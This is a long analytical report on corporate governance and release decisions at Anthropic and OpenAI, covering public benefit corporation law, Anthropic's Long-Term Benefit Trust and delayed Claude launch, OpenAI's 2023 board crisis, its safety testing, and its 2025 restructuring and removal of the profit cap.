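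The statute appears to prevent the public from suing Anthropic's directors for neglecting safety, though Perrigo thought this unclear. Directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Somebody harmed by a model might sue the company on other grounds, such as negligence, but could not sue under the balancing requirement without owning enough shares. Outsiders may not learn how the directors did the balancing. The company must report on its public benefit to stockholders at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

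For years there was little case law on how courts would treat a board that put the public ahead of stockholders. The clearest ruling came on 29 July 2026, in a case about MPower Financing, a student-loan company and PBC. The company was short of cash, and a committee of independent directors accepted a rescue in which two lenders would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price for stockholders, but the court held that PBC directors have no such obligation (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). It dismissed the claims because the committee was disinterested and the plaintiffs had challenged only its search for better offers, not how it balanced the other interests.

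The ruling would help a board that refused a profitable release, but also one that approved a risky release, since the MPower directors won without anyone examining how much they had benefited the public.

### Why a safety company sells frontier models

Anthropic builds and sells AI even though it believes the technology might be catastrophic. It argues that safety researchers need to study frontier models, the most capable ones available, and that commercial success helps pay for them. It also wants to start what it calls a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices, and they are unlikely to copy a company with little market presence.

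Another reason Amodei gave Perrigo was that the dangers are an empirical question. If making AI safe turned out to be nearly impossible, he would want strong evidence to show governments, and he thought a warning without it would not be credible. Jack Clark, a co-founder, described Anthropic's essential bet as showing that "a safer technology makes more money".

Training costs make the financial part of this argument plausible. Amodei said Claude 3, released in March 2024, cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and predicted that frontier models trained that year would cost about $1 billion each. Perrigo thought the trend pointed to about $10 billion for the next generation. Anthropic's two funding rounds in 2021 and 2022 raised $704 million, less than the cost of training one billion-dollar model, even before paying staff to study it.

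But researchers can study a model that nobody has bought. The need for money justifies selling something, but that could be last year's model, or the newest one sold only to a few large customers. To justify selling its best model widely, Anthropic also has to argue that it would otherwise fall behind and lose its influence.

Critics object that another strong competitor gives every developer a reason to hurry. A company that sells frontier models to pay for safety research may speed up development of the systems it worries about, and its investors will want growth whatever its founders intended. Amodei replies that staying out would not stop the others, because "anyone can build it if they have enough money", and that a careful company can at least change how they compete. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar safety policies after Anthropic published its own in 2023.

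That is real evidence of influence, though a company can easily publish a policy, and doing so gives little indication of what it will do when the policy becomes expensive to follow. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, told Perrigo that such commitments "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". The argument depends largely on how much Anthropic's presence speeds up its rivals, which is hard to measure. Amodei took that danger seriously enough in 2022 to keep a product off the market.

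### Claude in the summer of 2022

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had roughly 50 employees and had just finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude. According to Perrigo, Amodei knew that releasing it could bring fame and fortune. He decided to keep it inside the company and continue safety testing. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

His main reason was concern about how other companies would react. In a 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, he said "we were worried that it would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Perrigo had reported much the same motive two years earlier. Amodei compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Each AI company gains by releasing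 first, but all of them then have less time for testing.

Amodei called the delay "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI because of it. Perrigo wrote that it likely cost billions of dollars, without giving a calculation. Both were judging with hindsight. In mid-2022 ChatGPT had not yet shown how many people wanted a chatbot, and Anthropic was a tiny company that might have struggled to serve them. Amodei knowingly gave up a chance at a large business, which was worth much less than the business itself.

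Amodei thinks "probably the world gained a few months" from the delay. That is about the most it could have gained, since OpenAI launched its own chatbot roughly three months later. In 2024 he was less sure, saying he suspected withholding Claude had been right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

There is reasonably good evidence that Anthropic decided to hold the chatbot back. Perrigo spent three days at the company and interviewed Amodei and nine senior employees. The evidence for the motive comes mainly from Amodei's later statements, made when the story was already helping the company's reputation. Many people in AI safety took the decision as a sign that Anthropic would put safety before money.

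Holding back the chatbot is the best candidate so far for a case where a developer with a public mandate turned down revenue that an ordinary company would have taken. Many start-ups with an impressive product and little income would have launched. It is much harder to establish how much the mandate influenced the decision. Amodei made the choice as chief executive, no outside trust yet elected any directors, and several of the main investors shared his worries. PBC status gave him legal cover if a stockholder complained, but he might have done the same at an ordinary company with the same investors. He also says that a couple of other companies could see how powerful these models were. OpenAI was the first to act on this, so the others had apparently been waiting too, whatever their legal form.

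Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Amodei said the arms race had started, "so now we can release our model". By this account, a competitor's launch ended the delay, and would have done so even if Anthropic had learned nothing from its safety tests. This kind of restraint lasts only until a capable rival releases its model.

The March release was still limited. Early partners included the software company Notion, the question-and-answer site Quora and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and Vox reported that only people Anthropic had approved could use the first Claude. The general public got access with Claude 2 on 11 July 2023, about a year after Anthropic finished training its first chatbot.

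### A trust that elects directors

Anthropic did not think PBC status was enough. It wrote in 2023 that this status lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them "directly accountable to other stakeholders". Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors have a strong incentive to please them. Anthropic designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to change who elects directors. The company's 2021 investment documents included an earlier version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, but it was not due to elect any directors until 2023.

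After its funding round of May 2023, Anthropic created a special class of shares, Class T, which only the Trust can hold. The shares have almost no financial value. They carry the right to elect and remove some of the directors, and the number was to grow:

| Date | Seats the Trust could fill, out of five |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 |
| July 2024 | 2 |
| November 2024 | 3 |

The charter set the latest date for the third seat as 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post about the charter, gives the actual date as November 2024. Because Anthropic raised money quickly, investors lost their majority on the board two and a half years early. The Trust was slower to use its rights. It had planned to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic didn't announce the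 choice, Jay Kreps, until May 2024.

The five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The first group included Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The others ran charitable organisations. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Trustees elect their successors to one-year terms, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano the following April, and by June 2024 the Trust had replaced neither.

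Electing directors is not a veto over a release. Anthropic said that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, and that its concern would be long-range matters such as whether leaders had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks. To stop a particular model, the trustees would have to go through several steps:

1. They would need to find out about the release in time. They can request information, but Anthropic may refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' secrets. Their right to advance notice covers only certain actions that could significantly change the company.
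2. They would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or remove them and elect others.
3. Those directors would need a majority of the board. They would also owe the same balancing duty as their colleagues, so they could listen to the trustees and still vote for the release.
4. The board would then have to instruct the chief executive, and replace him if he refused.

A spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*) that the Trust itself could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even once it had filled three board seats. In 2023 it had filled only one of five, so it would have needed two more directors to agree with it.

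### Who can undo the Trust

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and made it possible to change it without the trustees' consent. It announced only that this would take "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* published the figures. There are two routes to a change in the Trust's charter rights:

| Approval needed | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
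|---|---|---|
| **Route 1, all three groups:** founders' voting shares | Majority | 75% |
| Series A (2021) preferred shares | Majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred shares | Majority | 75% |
| **Route 2:** all voting shares counted together | 75% | 85% |

Class T shares and non-voting shares do not count in either route. The charter also required approval by at least 75% of the board, or four directors on a board of five. Once the Trust had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have to agree to weaken the Trust.

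The charter alone would give strong protection, but there is also a Trust Agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Morley and colleagues write that a supermajority of stockholders can amend the arrangement without the trustees. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no way for stockholders to override the Trust in the charter as it stood in October 2026, and presumed that the agreement contains one. If it does, stockholders may not need the directors' approval.

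*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* concluded that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fried reads the Trust in almost the same way but approves of it. In a 2026 paper with Idan Reiter, he argues that the investors' power to end the Trust makes it workable, because trustees who know they can be removed will push the company toward their goals without going too far. He offers the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's as a warning. Its parent, Unilever, could not easily remove the independent directors who guarded the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to stop sales through the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions in market value, overrode the directors, and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

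Fried may be right that this makes the company more stable. It also means the Trust is likely to be effective in release decisions when caution costs investors a tolerable amount, and weakest when it costs them a great deal. As he acknowledges, nobody has yet tested the Trust under that kind of financial pressure.

### Amazon and Google buy in

Google joined Anthropic's $450 million funding round in May 2023, and in September Amazon committed up to $4 billion, more than five times what Anthropic had raised in its first two rounds. Whether these investors can vote matters because a large enough group of voting stockholders could change the Trust.

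Amazon and Google were to hold Class N shares in 2026, according to TheZvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic's *Form S-1* describes these as shares mainly for strategic business partners, with no vote except where the law requires one. The 2024 charter already provided for non-voting preferred shares, but it does not list their owners, so it does not prove that Amazon and Google accepted the same limit in 2023.

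Non-voting shares keep a large investor from electing directors, but they also let a supermajority of votes represent a smaller share of the company's value. Suppose a company has 100 equally valuable shares and 40 of them have no vote. Route 2 at 85% then requires 51 shares, just over half of the company's value. This gives more power to the people who hold the voting shares, including the founders.

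An investor can also have influence without votes. Amazon's cloud business supplied Anthropic with computing and sold Anthropic's models to customers, and it later became Anthropic's main provider of computing for training. Anthropic would also need more money, and Perrigo speculated in 2024 that large technology companies might demand a change to its public-benefit structure in return for their next investment.

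### The first Responsible Scaling Policy

In 2023 Anthropic also adopted the Responsible Scaling Policy, pledging not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had developed strong enough safety measures. Although the balancing duty lets directors weigh a danger against revenue, under the policy a sufficiently capable model can't be released until the safeguards are ready, however much revenue it would bring in.

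In an invented example, a model that crosses one of the levels would earn $50 million a month, and its safeguards would take four months to build. The safeguards would cost $30 million either way, but if Anthropic started work on them only when the model was finished, it would also forgo $200 million of income. Starting four months earlier would avoid that loss. The rule therefore gives even a purely commercial manager a good reason to spend on safety early.

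It gives the same manager a reason to conclude that the model falls just below the level, because then there is nothing to pay. Anthropic set the levels and judged its own models against them, and Strait's main complaint about such policies was that companies should not be "setting their own thresholds". The commitment was also voluntary, so Anthropic could rewrite it, and did so substantially in February 2026.

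The 2023 policy would probably not have kept Claude off the market in 2022. Amodei withheld that model because of how competitors might respond. The policy gave Anthropic a written reason to delay a model based only on what it could do and how well it was protected, so it did not cover a fairly harmless model that might make rivals hurry.

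## 2022–2024: ChatGPT's mass release and OpenAI's board crisis

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without expecting to start an arms race, and it had nearly dropped the product. Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on tools for particular fields, according to a press account quoted by Willison (2025). They revived it in November, after those tools failed to catch on inside the company and Stable Diffusion and similar products drew a lot of attention to AI. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reported that some employees thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model would bore people. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier, and Meta had withdrawn another AI system, Galactica, after three days.

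Some OpenAI employees who knew about the launch placed bets on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president reported a million users within five days, according to an account quoted by Willison (2023). Many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. By January ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023).

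OpenAI had widened access mainly by making its technology free and letting people use it without writing software. A review of the model's capabilities would probably have found little new, and it would not have addressed the worry about rivals that had made Amodei hold Claude back.

OpenAI's managers do not seem to have consulted the directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company before releasing ChatGPT. Helen Toner, who was a director when it launched, testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that the board learned of the launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed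 'chaos'*, 2026). Their accounts agree, although neither witness is neutral. Toner later voted to dismiss Altman, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

The directors responsible for upholding the Charter had no part in the release that did most to spread OpenAI's technology, although a manager could reasonably have thought beforehand that a free trial of an old model did not need the board's attention.

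### Subscriptions and Microsoft's $10 billion

In February 2023 OpenAI began selling a $20-a-month subscription, ChatGPT Plus, while keeping the free version. Microsoft had agreed in January to make an investment that MIT Technology Review put at $10 billion, and was building OpenAI's technology into Office and Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the partners wanted to "democratize A.I.", so OpenAI could present mass distribution as both part of its mission and a source of revenue.

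Fortune (2023) reporters who saw documents describing the deal concluded that OpenAI would "effectively have to hand over control" to Microsoft until it had repaid the investment and more. In *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*, Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2025) put Microsoft's stake at 49% and its share of profits at up to 75% until it recovered its money. At 75%, OpenAI would need about $17.3 billion in profit to repay Microsoft's total investment of roughly $13 billion.

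Fortune's conclusion was legally overstated, because the nonprofit's board could still dismiss the chief executive or refuse a release. But OpenAI could hardly earn profits on that scale without a mass product.

### Six months of testing for GPT-4

OpenAI prepared much more carefully for its next model, GPT-4. It hired about 50 academics and other experts to spend six months looking for dangerous behaviour in the model, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent.

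In its system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's risks, OpenAI wrote that without safeguards the model gave more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities. It could make some steps of a cyberattack cheaper, though it was not vastly better at hacking than earlier models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, at first to paying subscribers and to API customers from a waiting list.

OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 less than four months apart, under the same Charter and profit cap, so its legal form cannot explain why it treated them so differently. It seems to have based the amount of testing on each model's capability. Limiting GPT-4 to paying customers also suited the business because it gave people a reason to subscribe.

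### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

OpenAI's models also reached the public through Microsoft's products, so the two companies set up a joint review process in 2021 called the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft described the board in a document for the UK government, which AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* dates to 26 October 2023.

The companies agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review, either before a model's first release or before its later use in a product. Their teams then reported to the joint board in writing how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including by having testers attack the model. Microsoft separately reviewed each product that used the model. Microsoft said the joint board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

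In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a New York Times report carried by NZ Herald that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4, and he had heard that Microsoft ran the test without the joint board's approval. The joint board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely, he said, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

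A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a "predecessor" of the safety board had approved it. The reference to a predecessor is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier statement that the joint process dated from 2021, though the companies may have changed the board's name or membership.

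Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, and Microsoft had told Semafor in February 2023 that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models", though it could have switched models later. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that jurors at the 2026 trial heard testimony that GPT-4 had run in Bing in India before the joint board reviewed it. This makes Kokotajlo's version the more likely one. If it is right, one partner could skip the joint review without consequence.

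OpenAI was apparently more cautious than Microsoft about releasing an early version of GPT-4 in Bing. According to a Wall Street Journal report retold in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, OpenAI warned Microsoft that the model could give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, and Microsoft released the chatbot anyway. This is some evidence that a developer with a public mandate was more careful than an ordinary company with the same technology. But Bing was about to compete with ChatGPT, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want Microsoft to wait.

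### The board dismisses Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit had six directors. Investors had elected none of them, Microsoft had no seat, and a majority could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's consent. On 17 November four directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced the decision on behalf of the nonprofit's board, "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it (digidai, 2026, *OpenAI 2024-2025*), but gave no examples.

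| November 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17th | The board dismisses Altman and removes Greg Brockman as its chairman; Brockman resigns as OpenAI's president; Mira Murati, the technology chief, becomes interim chief executive |
| 19th | Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, replaces Murati |
| 20th | Nadella says Altman and Brockman will join Microsoft; OpenAI's employees threaten to follow them |
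| 22nd | Altman returns as chief executive under a mostly new board |

Tasha McCauley, one of the four directors, testified that the board heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. Of the 770 employees, 745 signed a letter threatening to resign unless the directors stepped down and reinstated Altman. Nadella publicly offered to hire them all, so they could threaten this with little fear of unemployment.

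They also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Kokotajlo's vested equity, for example, was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his wealth.

Not all of the 97% of employees who signed the letter did so to support faster commercial growth. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury in 2026 that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, refused to sign and said there was pressure to do so, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. He agreed that the directors should go, but objected that the letter did not ask for independent replacements.

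The directors lacked lasting support even from people who shared their complaints. Fortune (2025) reported that Murati and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had both questioned whether Altman was fit to lead. Sutskever voted for the dismissal and then recanted. Murati testified that Altman was at times deceptive, but she wanted him to stay because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and she pressed the directors for a fuller explanation. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

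### A badly used power or an unusable one

One explanation is that the directors used their power badly. They gave only one vague sentence to explain why they had dismissed a popular chief executive, and they had no successor ready who would stand by the decision. If they had given specific examples and won over Murati and other senior staff beforehand, some employees might have supported them and the company might have kept running.

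The other explanation is that better preparation would not have been enough. The board controlled the legal entity, but the staff could leave, and Microsoft could employ them and supply the computing. By 20 November the directors had two options:

- They could give way. The nonprofit would keep its formal control, but Altman would again manage releases.
- They could refuse and lose most of the staff to Microsoft, which already had rights to OpenAI's technology and could continue the work without a charter or a profit cap.

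Directors who cared only about humanity could reasonably have given way, because refusing could have moved the project beyond the nonprofit's control. Having no financial stake protected them from personal temptation, but it did not remove this risk.

Feldman and colleagues see OpenAI's history as a sign that its public and profit aims are incompatible. They quote two MIT professors who thought Altman's return left AI "in the hands of people focused on speed and profits". In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind similarly wrote in an open letter that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough to overcome companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight.

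There is probably truth in both explanations. The directors lost allies such as Murati by staying silent, but Nadella's offer made employees' threat to leave so credible. A later board that refused a very profitable release might face the same threat. It could at least point to a particular danger, and employees might accept a delay to one model more readily than the unexplained loss of their chief executive. The events of November 2023 are therefore good evidence that OpenAI's board depended on its staff and main investor, but weaker evidence that it could never have stopped a dangerous release.

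### What the law firm found

The new board had the law firm WilmerHale investigate Altman's dismissal. The investigation ran from December 2023 to March 2024, but OpenAI published only a summary of the findings (OODA Loop, 2024). According to OpenAI, the firm found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, and that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reported that the old board had acted in good faith but had not expected the dismissal to "destabilize" the company.

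WilmerHale also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. This is a rather weak defence of Altman, since a board can have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive even if nothing compels it to. Toner and McCauley answered that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", in a statement quoted in Techlife News' *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN AFTER INVESTIGATION* (2024).

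The dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances, according to Bloomberg Law's summary of the review in *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024). There is thus no documented dispute over a particular model that the board wanted to stop and Altman wanted to release.

The directors' complaints did include releases. digidai lists ChatGPT's launch among them, along with inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the Indian test as one of the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal. The review and these accounts are compatible if the directors objected mainly to how little Altman told them. McCauley testified that there were growing doubts about whether the board was exercising meaningful oversight, and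 a board that learns of a release only afterwards cannot use its power to refuse it.

### Twenty per cent of the computing

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than they are. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. That amount was fixed, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company secured more. If the total grew tenfold by 2027, the pledge would amount to 2% of it.

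The pledge therefore became easier to keep as OpenAI bought more computing. But ChatGPT's paying customers now competed with the team for chips.

Aschenbrenner, who worked on the team, said OpenAI broke the pledge when it changed its priorities after November 2023. OpenAI had fired him, so he had reason to be bitter, but thezvi found no denial from the company more than a week after he told his story. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Neither man gave figures, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

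Sutskever resigned the same month, and OpenAI moved the team's work to other parts of the company. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that by August only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained, and described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". In October OpenAI disbanded another team, AGI Readiness. This evidence concerns only staffing, Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, and OpenAI still had staff working on other kinds of safety. Still, the changes suggest that long-term safety research lost ground inside OpenAI while its products grew.

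Former employees' public statements from before May 2024 are probably an incomplete record. OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity. After Vox reported on the agreements that month, the company said it would drop the clause and had never taken back anyone's equity.

### The Preparedness Framework and GPT-4o

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, less than four weeks after Altman's return. Like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, it linked dangerous capabilities to conditions for release. OpenAI would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in areas such as cyberattacks and weapons, and deploy a model only if it rated medium or lower after safeguards.

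A new Safety Advisory Group would review the test reports and send them to executives and directors at the same time. According to Tong's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*, executives would decide, but the board could reverse their decision. This power added little, since the board could already dismiss the chief executive. The reports probably mattered more, because directors would no longer depend on him to tell them about a model's risks. Lokmat Times reported that OpenAI also promised regular safety drills to test the system against "the pressures of our business and our own culture".

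OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and offered it to free users as well as subscribers. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply the framework. Some safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. Testers compressed the evaluations into a single week, and one person told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

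Fortune (2024) later reported that staff had nine days to test GPT-4o. The two reports may cover different parts of the work, but either period is much shorter than the six months that outside experts had with GPT-4. GPT-4o may have needed less testing if it was not much more dangerous than its predecessor, and employees expected it to pass.

OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. She said it had carried out extensive internal and external tests and had initially held back some multimedia features for further safety work. A member of the preparedness team said one week was enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for several weeks and had evaluators ready in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the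 Safety Advisory Group to expect little time to study the results.

The team and OpenAI's leaders had agreed in April that if the tests found something alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution, and it also let the company keep its launch date whatever the tests found. Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future. In May 2024, the company had already announced a board committee on safety and security, which OpenAI (2025) described as overseeing major releases.

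## 2024–2025: Funding terms and the end of OpenAI's profit cap

In autumn 2024, OpenAI was on track for $3.6 billion in revenue that year and a loss of more than $5 billion, according to ThePrint. It needed outside money to cover the loss. Investors could not choose who ran the company, because the nonprofit's board controlled it, but they could attach conditions to their money. Their main condition was that OpenAI change its structure.

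### Money that OpenAI might have to give back

In October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion. heise online's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co* describes the investment as bonds that the investors could convert into slightly more than 4% of the shares if OpenAI met their conditions within two years. If it failed, they could ask for their money back or renegotiate the price. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that OpenAI would have to repay the full sum with 9% interest.

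Compounded over two years, that comes to about $7.8 billion, roughly one and a half times the loss OpenAI expected for 2024. Renegotiating could also have been expensive. An investor who put in $1 billion at the original valuation was due about 0.64% of the company. Halving the valuation would have raised that share to 1.27% and reduced everyone else's stake, including the employees'.

In the next, much larger round, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank agreed on 31 March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion, and planned for co-investors to provide $10 billion of that, according to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). Half of the $40 billion depended on OpenAI restructuring and lifting the cap on investors' returns by the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*.

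Together, the two rounds made $26.6 billion depend on a new structure, more than seven times OpenAI's 2024 revenue. OpenAI's managers agreed to these terms and also wanted a new structure, so the terms don't show that investors forced it on the company. But the terms made it much harder to change course, because a director who later wanted to keep the cap would have had to say where else OpenAI could find the money.

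### OpenAI's case for ordinary shares

On 27 December, OpenAI (2024) explained why it wanted to change its structure. When it created the capped-profit company in 2019, it thought building AGI would take about $10 billion. By the end of 2024, large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI wrote that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It added that its board could not directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission.

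The funding terms support the view that investors wanted ordinary shares, but they are weaker evidence that OpenAI could not have raised enough money without offering them. Investors who expect a company to drop its profit cap have no reason to invest on the old terms, so nobody found out how much OpenAI could have raised with the cap in place. OpenAI did not discuss a higher cap as an alternative, although that might have satisfied some investors.

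Under the December plan, the for-profit company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares, and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its rights for shares and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. The plan would have left the nonprofit very rich but with no special power over which models OpenAI released.

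The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported a warning from Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, that a well-funded nonprofit on the side would leave the company too free to become a "normal company". Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI employees and legal advocates, appealed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In the campaign's *An Open Letter*, the signatories asked why safeguards that Altman had told Congress in 2023 were important had become obstacles by 2024. Other nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in April 2025. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

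The attorneys general could intervene because OpenAI's parent was a charity. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired an independent financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

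### The nonprofit keeps control and the cap goes

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, a decision it said followed talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. It would still remove the profit cap. Altman told employees that capped profits "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many strong AI companies.

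He seems to argue that competition will limit any one company's profits, so a cap is no longer needed. But if investors had expected never to reach the cap, they would have had little reason to make $20 billion depend on its removal. They probably thought there was a fair chance of reaching it, especially since later investors had lower caps than the first.

Altman also linked the change to wider access, writing that making OpenAI's models "broadly available to all of humanity" currently required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. OpenAI could not meet demand and had to limit usage. He recalled that many people around OpenAI in its early days thought only a trusted few should have powerful AI, and said the company was now committed to putting it in everyone's hands.

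If OpenAI's mission is to provide wide access, then a shortage of capital keeps it from serving humanity, and removing the profit cap to attract investment advances the mission. A director who accepts this reasoning will rarely see a conflict between revenue and the mission. The founders had also wanted broad distribution, but in 2015 they didn't think it would require investors.

### What the investors gained and the nonprofit gave up

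OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, replacing capped interests with ordinary shares in a new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI. The Foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion, which valued the whole company at $500 billion. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to making society more resilient to AI.

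The Foundation received much more than the roughly $30 billion stake that press reports in January 2025 had suggested. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calculates that $30 billion would be 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

Whether the exchange was good for the nonprofit depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. The columnist Matt Levine estimated that the old caps added up to $272 billion. If that is right, investors and employees would have received the first $272 billion that OpenAI paid out, and the nonprofit everything after that. With ordinary shares, the nonprofit instead gets 26% of all payouts, starting with the first dollar.

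| Total OpenAI ever pays out | Nonprofit under the caps | Foundation with 26% | Everyone else under the caps | Everyone else with 74% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion | $200 billion | $148 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion | $272 billion | $272 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion | $272 billion | $740 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4,728 billion | $1,300 billion | $272 billion | $3,700 billion |

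The two arrangements pay the nonprofit the same when the total, *V*, satisfies *V* − 272 = 0.26*V*, which gives about $368 billion. The nonprofit does better with shares below that amount and worse above it. At $1 trillion, the share arrangement gives investors $468 billion that the nonprofit would otherwise receive.

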